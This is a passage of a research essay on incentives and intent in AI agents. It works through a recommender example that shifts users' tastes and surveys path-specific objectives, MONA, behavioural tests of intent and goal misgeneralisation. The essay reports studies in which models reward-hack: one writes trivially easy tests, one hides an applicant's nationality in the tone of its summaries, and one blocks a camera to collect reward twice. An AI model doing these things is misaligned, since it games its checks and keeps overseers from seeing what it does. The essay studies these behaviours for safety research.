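If a path through a variable creates an incentive, cutting the path should remove the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences to make the predictions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, suggests training that model on users who have each seen only one post, so that its predictions do not include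 the effect of earlier posts.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this approach. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Examples are a person's political beliefs, which it may be unethical to rank, and the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately. The engineers choose a baseline action and compute the reward for each candidate action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under the baseline, while everything else responds to the candidate action. They then train the agent to maximise this *path-specific objective*.

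With Shift as the delicate variable and the neutral item as the baseline, each item earns the reward it would earn if it left tastes alone. This turns the blocking test into a training objective. If the engineers chose the series as the baseline instead, they would get the guarantee test. In the plain version, the neutral item would then earn more than the series, as it did in that test, so the trained recommender would show it to everyone, and nobody would come back. Farquhar and colleagues say some baselines give more useful comparisons than others. They prefer simulating a trustworthy default policy, but also suggest using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes or holding that state at its current value.

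In a demonstration of the method, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person as still standing there, so it values the short path at nothing and takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. In a test, the path-specific agent acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident, and its average reward rose to 1.43. When the same behaviour was scored with a penalty of 11 for barging, it got 0.9, while the ordinary agent got −1.

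Farquhar and colleagues say such agents do not intend to affect the delicate state. They justify this by assuming, with a citation to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that an agent influences a variable intentionally if it influences the variable and has an incentive to control it. For the recommender, this assumption conflicts with the definition they cite. In the plain version, the recommender changes tastes but has no incentive to control Shift, so the change is unintentional under the assumption, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition makes it intentional when the neutral item is the alternative. In the noisy version, the change is intentional under the assumption and unintentional under the definition.

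### When the remaining route is enough

The barging agent changed its behaviour because the short path was worthless unless the person moved. The series, however, stays valuable if we remove Shift. In the plain version, the series earns 0.9 and the neutral item earns 0 under both the ordinary and the path-specific objectives. The recommender therefore learns to show the series under either objective, and users' tastes change just as much.

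In the noisy version, the path-specific objective lowers the reward for the series from 0.88 to 0.80, which is still far more than the neutral item earns. This affects which item training favours only if the catalogue includes *b*. Under the ordinary objective, the series beats *b* by 0.08. Under the path-specific one, they tie at 0.80, so training no longer favours the item that changes tastes. If the series suited 91% of users instead of 90%, the recommender would go back to showing it to everyone.

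Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable by more than some threshold from where a baseline policy would leave it. When the series and the neutral item are the only options, the path-specific recommender has an impact incentive on Shift, because its only optimal policy changes tastes. Adding *b* removes this incentive, because choosing *b* is also optimal.

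Engineers who want to prevent the change could subtract a penalty for it, called an impact measure. In the plain version, any positive penalty would make the recommender prefer *b* to the series, but without *b* the recommender would give up the series only if the penalty exceeded 0.9. An impact measure also gives the agent a reason to control the delicate variable, since it now gains by keeping that variable at the baseline. Such a recommender might hide a good documentary about gardening because it could give users a new interest. Carey considers such control appropriate for some problems, such as protecting users from political extremism promoted by content creators, but prefers path-specific objectives where people should remain free to discover new interests.

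### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them, and those who get good recommendations use the service more. The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, *population-based training* replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

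Krueger and colleagues built the simulation to study incentives that a learning algorithm can hide. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Training a recommender only on the current click does not reward it for changing users now in ways that make them easier to predict later. Population-based training can reveal that incentive because it copies the networks that score better, and networks score better when their users have become more predictable. In the simulation, population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further.

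Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as an ordinary variable. They ran 20 copies of the environment for 2,000 steps, with 100 random seeds, and used the path-specific objective to decide which networks to copy. All three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Even recommending articles at random changed interests somewhat, because users always came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender changed interests faster because it showed people the same topics repeatedly.

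The method depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives use as a mallet. The simulated users were not stable, and neither are the users in the running example, because showing them something they like is enough to change their tastes.

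Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. They first tried it on two simple tests, each with an intended way to do well and an unintended one. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses 0.5 reward now and gains 1 on the next step, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should defect. Ordinary learners did defect, but population-based training often produced cooperators. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% with 10 learners and very frequent copying.

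Context swapping didn't work well in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues say this is because swapping only weakens the incentive, since learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, and because the copies drift apart over time. In their own runs, swapping slowed the change in interests at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more.

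### Influence without an incentive

In the prisoner's dilemma test, Krueger and colleagues also trained an agent by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. They used no population-based training and set the algorithm to ignore all future reward. We would not expect cooperation from that objective alone, but in three of five runs the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it has just received the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The algorithm credited the benefit to the current action, so this correlation in the data had the same effect as an incentive that the objective had left out.

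Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with a more general objection of this kind. If a delicate variable carries information about the agent's utility, the agent may influence that variable systematically even without an incentive to. For example, the content that best fits someone's present worldview might also be the most likely to radicalise them. An agent that selects only for fit would then radicalise people as reliably as one trying to. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

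Proxies can also corrupt the objective itself. Suppose that only changed tastes bring users back, and Match does nothing. With Shift removed, the series should earn −0.1 and the recommender should drop it. But the engineers have to estimate what the series would earn if it didn't change tastes, and in the plain version every user who saw it got both effects. A model in which Match causes all the returns fits those records perfectly and estimates the reward for the series at 0.9. The recommender therefore keeps showing the series, and users keep coming back through the route the engineers thought they had removed. The noisy version gives better data, at least if the engineers can measure tastes, because some users get Match without Shift and do not return.

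Whether an incentive exists can depend on what one counts as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner whose action affects a later state and, through it, the reward. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the later state. But one can also describe the same system by treating only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value as the agent. That estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the later state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. Under this second description, a recommender that picks the item with the highest learned score could lack any incentive to change users' tastes, even though the scores are high because changed tastes brought users back.

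### Removing rewards that arrive later

Another approach removes routes whose reward arrives in later steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps are not credited to earlier ones. They prove that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have incentives on all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

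The MONA paper tests the method on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then bad code. With MONA, it earned lower measured rewards but wrote code that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality perfectly predict the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and its accuracy fell sharply when they changed only the nationality. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without that information. In the third task, set in a small grid, an ordinary agent, but not a MONA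 agent, learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice.

The improvement depended on how the overseer's judgment was produced. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The cheating returned because the model being trained learned to encode nationality for the frozen copy.

MONA targets behaviour that works only when at least two steps are combined, which is nearly the opposite of redundancy. In the running example, a single recommendation produces both effects, and both contribute to the same reward, so MONA would not separate them. If Shift brought users back only months later, MONA could remove that part of the reward, but the series would still earn its immediate reward through Match. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that their method removes the training incentive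 for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that the trained policy never cheats.

### Whether intent belongs to the policy or to its training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines the gap between an incentive and what a network learns. The essay treats a trained system as a collection of computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations whose actions earn reward. Several quite different motivations can lead to equally rewarded actions. A system might seek reward for its own sake, seek it as a means to some long-term goal, or have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Which one develops depends partly on influences other than reward, such as earlier training on human text and how simple each motivation is to represent.

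One run of the MONA loan task illustrates those other influences. The researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summary, but the ordinarily trained model still did not mention it and continued to encode it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already disposed not to mention nationality, so it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour during training. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but not pursued.

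A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why it matters whether a system seeks reward or has a patchwork of habits, even when behaviour in training is identical. Once deployed, a system that seeks reward may look for new ways to get it, while one with a patchwork of habits probably will not. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motivations might change through its own reflection, which could be the larger influence.

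Removing Shift from the recommender's objective does not necessarily remove a network's tendency to seek Shift. When the series and the neutral item are the only options, a network that selects for changes in taste still picks the series and earns the full reward, even though the objective no longer rewards the change itself.

The plain version also gives a reason not to locate intent in the training objective. Each of the two items earns the same reward under the ordinary objective as under the path-specific one. If engineers trained one network on each objective, with the same starting weights and random draws, every update would be the same, and so would the finished networks. Attributing intent according to the objective would mean that one network intended to change tastes and the other did not, although they would behave identically in every situation. The objective may show what the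 engineers were trying to achieve, and it matters for judging their conduct, but it gives no basis for attributing different intents to identical policies.

Training on the two objectives can produce different networks only if some item earns a different reward under each. Suppose the catalogue gains an item *c* that changes tastes without suiting the user and costs the same to recommend. The rewards in the plain version are as follows.

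| Item | Effects | Ordinary reward | Reward with Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Match and Shift | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Documentary *b* | Match | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Item *c* | Shift | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Neutral item | Neither | 0 | 0 |

When the choice is between *c* and the neutral item, a network that selects for changes in taste will pick *c*. Ordinary training rewards that choice, but path-specific training discourages it. However, a network could learn to avoid only *c* and still favour other items that change tastes. It would earn the full reward under the path-specific objective until training offered it another item like *c*.

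## Designing experiments that separate the routes

Observing a network under training conditions, for any length of time, would not show whether a network that avoids item *c* still picks the series for its effect on tastes.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that past behaviour may not be enough to predict an agent's choices in new conditions, even when the agent is competent and its goal is known. In the paper's example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' blood pressure and recovery. Two causal models fit everything it has seen, and in both of them treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. If new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, treatment 1 is better by 80% to 20% in one model, while treatment 0 is better by 80% to 40% in the other. The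 system's past choices don't show which model it uses, so nobody can predict what it will prescribe to the new patients.

The recommender's record has a similar gap, because it contains nobody whose tastes changed without the series. Even if we knew that the recommender's only goal was returns, we could not tell from the record whether it would drop the series once Shift was guaranteed.

### A definition of intent based on behaviour

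Ward and colleagues define intent behaviourally by how an agent responds to such guarantees. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would then follow. The agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy. This definition uses an observed change of policy where their earlier one compared utilities. As before, the guarantee may need to cover several outcomes, each in selected settings, and it must be minimal.

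They prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one under two assumptions. The first, *robust optimality*, is that the agent follows a policy that maximises its expected utility under every intervention. The second is that the agent chooses its actual policy over the alternative only if it gains strictly more by doing so.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose that guaranteeing Shift makes an optimal agent switch from the series to the neutral item. The series is worth the same as before, because the guarantee supplies only what the series would have produced anyway. The neutral item must therefore now be worth at least as much as the series, which is the subjective condition for intent. Conversely, suppose the neutral item is worth at least as much as the series once Shift is guaranteed. If it is worth more, an optimal agent must switch. If the two are tied, an optimal agent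 could choose either, and only the assumption about strict gain ensures that it switches.

The utility in this theorem need not be the engineers' reward. A network whose utility depends only on Match can be robustly optimal for Match, and the behavioural definition then correctly classifies it as not intending Shift. Without robust optimality, the definition attributes intent too readily, because it treats any change of policy as a sign of intent. For example, suppose a network chooses the neutral item whenever a user's profile looks odd. If an experimenter guarantees an effect in a way that makes the profile look odd, the network switches to the neutral item and is classified as intending that effect.

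### Five policies under six conditions

Five policies all recommend the series in training. The Match-seeker values only Match and the Shift-seeker values only Shift, each at 1. The return-seeker values a return visit at 1, however it comes about. The both-valuer values each effect separately at 0.5. The last policy recommends the series out of habit. Recommending the series carries a penalty of 0.1, as before, and we assume for now that every policy except the habitual one knows about the intervention and responds optimally. The table shows what each would choose in the plain version.

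| Policy | Intact | Block Shift | Block Match | Block both | Guarantee Shift | Guarantee Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-seeker | *a* | *a* | *n* | *n* | *a* | *n* |
| Shift-seeker | *a* | *n* | *a* | *n* | *n* | *a* |
| Return-seeker | *a* | *a* | *a* | *n* | *n* | *n* |
| Both-valuer | *a* | *a* | *a* | *n* | *a* | *a* |
| Habit | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* |

Blocking a single effect is enough to identify the Match-seeker and the Shift-seeker, because each drops the series when the effect it seeks is blocked. But no combination of blocks separates the return-seeker from the both-valuer, since each drops the series when both effects are blocked and keeps it otherwise.

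Guarantees separate the return-seeker from the both-valuer. Once Shift is guaranteed, the return-seeker drops the series to save the 0.1, but the both-valuer can still gain 0.5 from Match, so it keeps recommending the series.

Guaranteeing one effect at a time can't distinguish the both-valuer from the habit, because each keeps the series whichever effect is guaranteed. Blocking both effects distinguishes them, as would guaranteeing both. Three conditions are therefore enough to distinguish all five policies: blocking both effects, guaranteeing only Shift, and guaranteeing only Match.

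A row of six *a*'s is weaker evidence of habit than it looks. A policy would produce the same row if it never detected the interventions, or if it sought some effect the experimenter hadn't thought of, such as giving users something to discuss with friends.

### Making the choice cost enough

Without a penalty for recommending the series, either item would earn the return-seeker 1 after a guarantee, so it would have no reason to stop recommending the series. Under Ward and colleagues' assumption about strict gain, it would switch in such a tie. For their test for agency in *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead assume that an agent always breaks ties in the same order. A return-seeker that ranked the series first would then keep recommending it, and we would learn nothing from the guarantee. The penalty removes the tie, so we don't have to choose between these assumptions.

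The charge also has to be large enough to affect what the policy does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses policy oracles that may fall short of the optimum by up to a fixed amount, called the regret bound. In our example, switching after a guarantee gains exactly 0.1, so a return-seeker with a regret bound of 0.1 could keep the series and stay within its bound.

Testing several charges gives more information than testing one. At a charge of 0.6, blocking Shift makes the both-valuer drop the series, since Match alone is worth only 0.5 to it, while the return-seeker still gains 0.4 and continues. So blocks can separate these two policies if the experimenter raises the charge. With Shift blocked, the charge at which a policy gives up the series measures what Match is worth to it, which is 0.5 for the both-valuer and 1 for the return-seeker.

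In the noisy version, I would also guarantee Shift for every user. The formal test guarantees it only for the 80% of users whose tastes the series would have changed, which is why it found no intent to cause Shift at a penalty of 0.1. If the experimenter instead changes everyone's tastes, the neutral item earns 1 and the series earns 0.9, so the return-seeker switches to the neutral item. All five rows of the table then hold in the noisy version too.

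### Making sure the policy can notice

Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made afterwards. The agent can adapt only to the first kind. Secretly preventing the series from changing a user's tastes is the second kind, so a frozen network couldn't respond to it, whatever the network was seeking.

A frozen network follows the same rule throughout, so an experimenter can only check whether that rule gives different actions for different inputs. The intervention must therefore be visible in those inputs. For example, a user's profile might show that their tastes have already changed, or that they have never changed in response to anything. A network with memory might instead learn from a series of trials that Shift no longer happens.

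A policy that fails to notice a change can produce a misleading row. A Shift-seeker that could not detect any change to Shift would recommend the series under all six conditions, producing the same row as a habit. A return-seeker with the same limitation would choose *a* in every condition except the last, because under "block both" it would still expect Shift to bring the user back. That row is not in the table, so the experimenter would at least know that something was wrong.

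A useful check is to train another network on the same inputs and reward it only for changing tastes. If that network doesn't respond to the interventions on Shift, the inputs probably don't convey them. If it does, the information is available, but the network under test may still not use it.

### Changing the effect and nothing else

We usually infer people's beliefs from their goals and actions, or their goals from their beliefs and actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both beliefs and goals, so behaviour alone supports many interpretations. An intervention that changes the effect makes this worse if it also changes the system's goal or its understanding of the situation.

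Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the extra sentence named the explosive, and it might have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm. A recommender built on a language model could react the same way to a note that a user's tastes "have already been changed", even if it had never tried to change them.

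Unfamiliar inputs cause similar trouble. An artificial profile of someone whose tastes changed without the series might make the network behave erratically, so real users whose tastes drifted for other reasons would be better subjects. The experimenter should also alter some profiles just as much in ways unrelated to Match, Shift or returning. If the network drops the series for those users too, it is probably reacting to the profile's oddness.

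### Testing the trained policy or training a new one

An experimenter could also change the environment and train a new network in it, but this would only show what the reward favours there. It cannot show which of the five policies the engineers already have. Suppose they retrain the recommender from scratch under each of the six conditions, with the original reward. If training works, the new networks will choose *a*, *a*, *a*, *n*, *n*, *n*, because those choices earn the most. This matches the return-seeker's row, but the result would be the same even if the original network had been a Match-seeker or a habit.

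Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in their account of agency. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when considered together with its design process. Likewise, a reinforcement learning process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

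*Robust agents learn causal world models* notes that a policy oracle specifies which policy the agent returns in a changed environment, not how the agent arrives at it. The definition therefore leaves open whether the experimenter retrains the network. Retraining tests the training process for behavioural intent. If training continues from the existing network, the network's choices before the first update are evidence about it, and later choices increasingly reflect the new training.

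Retraining is still useful for checking an objective. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks so that it would gain nothing by changing users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers fit the prediction model to past user data, a change in how users react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore the trained recommender. Experimenters could expose this dependence, which the original causal graph does not show, by changing users' reactions, collecting new data and retraining both the prediction model and the recommender.

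### Testing for agency when routes are redundant

To find out what a system adapts to, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism*, a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. Blocking Shift, for example, changes Shift's mechanism. Their leave-one-out procedure changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for every combination of values the others could take. If the system's policy changes in any of these comparisons, the procedure draws an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.

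This procedure works despite redundancy because it includes the combinations that a simple blocking test omits. Blocking Shift changes the return-seeker's choice when Match is also blocked, and that one comparison is enough for an arrow from Shift. The Match-seeker doesn't respond to Shift in any combination, so it gets no arrow from Shift.

A further step tests whether changed tastes are an end for the policy or only a means to a return visit. The experimenter cuts the link from Shift to whatever it affects, so that changed tastes no longer bring anyone back, and then varies Shift's mechanism again. The policy still responds if changed tastes are an end, but not if they are only a means.

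An arrow shows only that the system would respond to Shift under some arrangement of the other mechanisms, not that Shift is a reason for what the system does now. If Shift is currently inert but the experimenter can make returns depend on it, a return-seeker would adapt to that change and the procedure would draw an arrow. The search also grows quickly with the number of routes. With ten possible routes, each either open or blocked, testing each one means trying 512 combinations of the other nine.

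A reader commenting on the post announcing *Discovering Agents* objected that outside a simulator, one often cannot intervene on mechanisms and can only observe their results. The reader added that a reflective agent, such as a person, can change its policy after a single event, which makes it harder to distinguish a mechanism from an ordinary variable. These objections don't matter much for a small frozen network in a simulator, but both would matter for a deployed system that keeps learning from real users.

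### Offering each effect separately

Another way to separate the routes is to keep the users the same and change the items the network can choose from. Suppose that in one trial it can choose between the series and the documentary *b*, which produces Match without Shift. In a separate trial, it can choose between the series and item *c*, which produces Shift without Match. Both *b* and *c* have a cost of, say, 0.05, slightly less than that of the series.

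| Policy | Series or cheaper *b* | Series or cheaper *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Match-seeker | *b* | Series |
| Shift-seeker | Series | *c* |
| Return-seeker | *b* | *c* |
| Both-valuer | Series | Series |
| Habit | Series | Series |

These choices separate the policies in the same way as the two guarantees do. A network that needs only Match switches to *b*, and one that needs only Shift switches to *c*. Without the discount, the return-seeker would have no preference between the series and either alternative. In the noisy version, the discount must exceed 0.08 for *b* and 0.18 for *c* to make up for the users whom only the missing effect would have brought back.

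The experimenter has to find items that really produce one effect without the other, but does not have to invent a person whose tastes changed without the series. The network also has to have learned what those items do. If it has never recommended *b*, it might fail to switch simply because it has learned nothing about *b*.

### Running the experiment in a simulator

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for experiments like these. The analyst first probes a trained agent in test environments to find out which questions are worth asking. The analyst then chooses a few variables, writes down the competing causal hypotheses, and estimates any unknown probabilities from simulated runs. The resulting causal model is used to answer questions about the agent, and the analyst checks the answers in the simulator, which can rewind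 a run, change something, and continue from that point.

One of their environments is a maze in which the reward is always on the left when the floor is sand and on the right when it is grass. An agent that finds the reward could be following either the reward or the floor. The analyst breaks this correlation by moving the reward in some runs and changing the floor in others. Match and Shift are also correlated in the recommender's training, and the six conditions break that correlation.

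Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to prefer red rewards and another to prefer green, recorded how each behaved, and used those records to infer which kind of agent an unknown one was. An auditor could do the same with reference networks trained to follow each row of the table. If every network departs from its row 5% of the time and all five policies were equally likely beforehand, a network that exactly matches the return-seeker's row in one trial under each condition has about a 99% probability of being a return-seeker. That figure assumes the network is one of the five. Déletang and colleagues warn that such inferences mean little without a suitable population of agents for comparison.

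They used 1,000 simulated runs for most of their estimates, and say that analysts should ideally report confidence intervals as well. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. In the noisy version, blocking Shift lowers the return rate from 0.98 to 0.90. An experimenter needs about 140 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. If Match failed for only one user in a thousand, the difference would be 0.0008, and the experiment would need about 14,700 users in each group.

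The same arithmetic applies to the network's choices if they vary between users or runs. Finding no change also requires a sample. If a network recommends the series in all 100 trials with Shift guaranteed, it could still switch to the neutral item up to about 3% of the time, at 95% confidence.

A simulator reduces the number of users needed because it can run the same user twice with the same random draws, with and without the intervention. Any difference between the two runs must then be due to the intervention. If blocking Shift keeps 8% of users from returning, testing 36 simulated users gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

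### Scoring a policy by how often it reaches an outcome

Instead of asking whether a policy changes under an intervention, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how close it comes to making an event as likely as possible. They compute the probability of the event under the agent's policy, P(π), and under the policies that make it least and most likely, P(min) and P(max). The *intention-quotient* is

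(P(π) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min)).

A score of 1 means that no available policy would make the event more likely. The denominator, called the *scope of agency*, measures how much influence the agent could have had. If it is small, the score provides little evidence about intent.

In the main example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The method requires a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 to report evidence of intent. The recorded run gives 0.73 and 0.18, so the method generates similar scenarios by varying the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 scenarios in all, the averages reach 0.84 and 0.50, and the method reports evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. A second driving policy stays near 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, so the method reaches no verdict on it. *Towards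 Responsible AI* describes the advantage of this approach as giving degrees of evidence where other methods give a yes or no.

The method is weak when effects are redundant. In the noisy recommender, the series produces Shift for 80% of users and the neutral item for none, so a policy that always recommends the series has a quotient of 1 for Shift, with a scope of 0.8. The Match-seeker and the habit both get that score, and the policy's quotient for Match is also 1. Adding an item that changes the tastes of 95% of users would lower the quotient for Shift only to 0.84, still above the method's threshold. The method detects that the policy produces nearly as much Shift as it could, but this is also true of a policy that produces Shift by accident while pursuing Match.

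Adding scenarios in which Shift is blocked does not help, because no policy can then produce Shift and the scope is 0. If the experimenter guarantees Match, however, the Match-seeker and the return-seeker switch to the neutral item, and their quotients for Shift fall to 0. The Shift-seeker, the both-valuer and the habit stay at 1, so the experimenter still has to block both effects to identify the habit. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that not knowing the agent's beliefs is an inherent limitation of their method, and they leave agents with several intentions to future work.

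### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts the policy

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a proposed goal predicts what a policy does. They imagine agents that pursue the goal with varying competence but otherwise act as randomly as possible. They find the agent that best predicts the policy's choices and measure how much better it does than random guessing. With two possible actions, the score runs from 0 to log 2 (about 0.69). A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese.

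Under training conditions, all five recommenders score 0.69 for Match, for Shift and for returns, because recommending the series is the best way to achieve each goal. The scores diverge only when the conditions vary. If the six conditions are equally common and the network can see which one it is in, the return-seeker still scores 0.69 for returns but only 0.03 for Match.

The habit scores 0.23 for returns under those six conditions, although it isn't pursuing anything. It chooses wrongly in three of them, but the penalty for each mistake is only 0.1, and the measure treats mistakes with small penalties as ones that a fairly competent return-seeker might make. If the penalty for the series were 0.5, the habit's score would be 0.

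## What experiments on trained agents and language models have found

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment mentioned earlier, in which an agent kept running to the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin to a random place. The agent starts at the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end, so an agent that wanted the coin would have played every level the same way as one that wanted to reach the end.

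An agent that runs to the right will pick up many coins by accident, so its collection rate alone is weak evidence that it is pursuing them. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, and notes that it kept moving right past the coin. Using the same calculation as for the recommender's users, an experimenter would need about 2,900 levels per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

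Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin more often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, a little variety wasn't enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese spread over larger areas around it. Agents still relied on the corner unless the area was quite large. Because all of these agents were new networks, the results show which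 goals different training produces but not which goal the original agent had.

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition of intent to the original agent. With the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. They concede that a complete test would check every minimal set of outcomes, and that this one shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. This limitation matters because an agent that valued both the coin and the end of the level would also carry on after getting the coin. The agent also ran past coins it could have collected, which is better evidence that it did not value both.

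They say that an agent given varied training did intend to get the coin, because it no longer travelled to the end of the level once the coin was in front of it. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, however, taking the coin ended the level, so an agent that took a coin at its feet could not have continued, whatever it intended. These agents' success at finding coins in many different places is more convincing evidence of intent.

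### What the agent pursued instead

"Reach the end" could mean at least two things, moving right or getting to the wall that the coin was always next to. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

This finding conflicted with the estimates made by another part of the same system. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward each situation will lead to. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, so anyone who took them as a record of the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop there.

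The experiment doesn't show whether moving right was a goal or a habit. In a separate test on a small grid, Langosco and colleagues compared how well a policy's path could be predicted by assuming it was heading for some particular square or by assuming it was following an arbitrary rule. One policy reliably went to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability was 0.0674. By this standard, competence in new situations is evidence of a goal, even if the goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

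Two of their other experiments resemble the recommender case more closely. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so colour and shape always went together. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. This is like offering the recommender one item that only suits the user and another that only changes the user's tastes. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour evidently influenced its choice more than shape did. But an agent that responded only to colour would make the same choice as one that responded to both, but more strongly to colour. Trials with a red line and no gem would help to distinguish the two.

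In the other experiment, the agent may have come to value a means as an end. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. If a recommender had learned to value changed tastes in this way, it would keep changing users' tastes even after this had stopped bringing users back.

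### Examples that fit two rules

The same ambiguity can arise within a single prompt to a language model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was given pairs of numbers, each with an answer, and had to continue the pattern. In the ambiguous version, the examples mapped [2, 5] to 2 and [4, 3] to 4, so the rule could be "pick the first number" or "pick the even number". In the control version, at least one example had the even number second, which left only the even-number rule.

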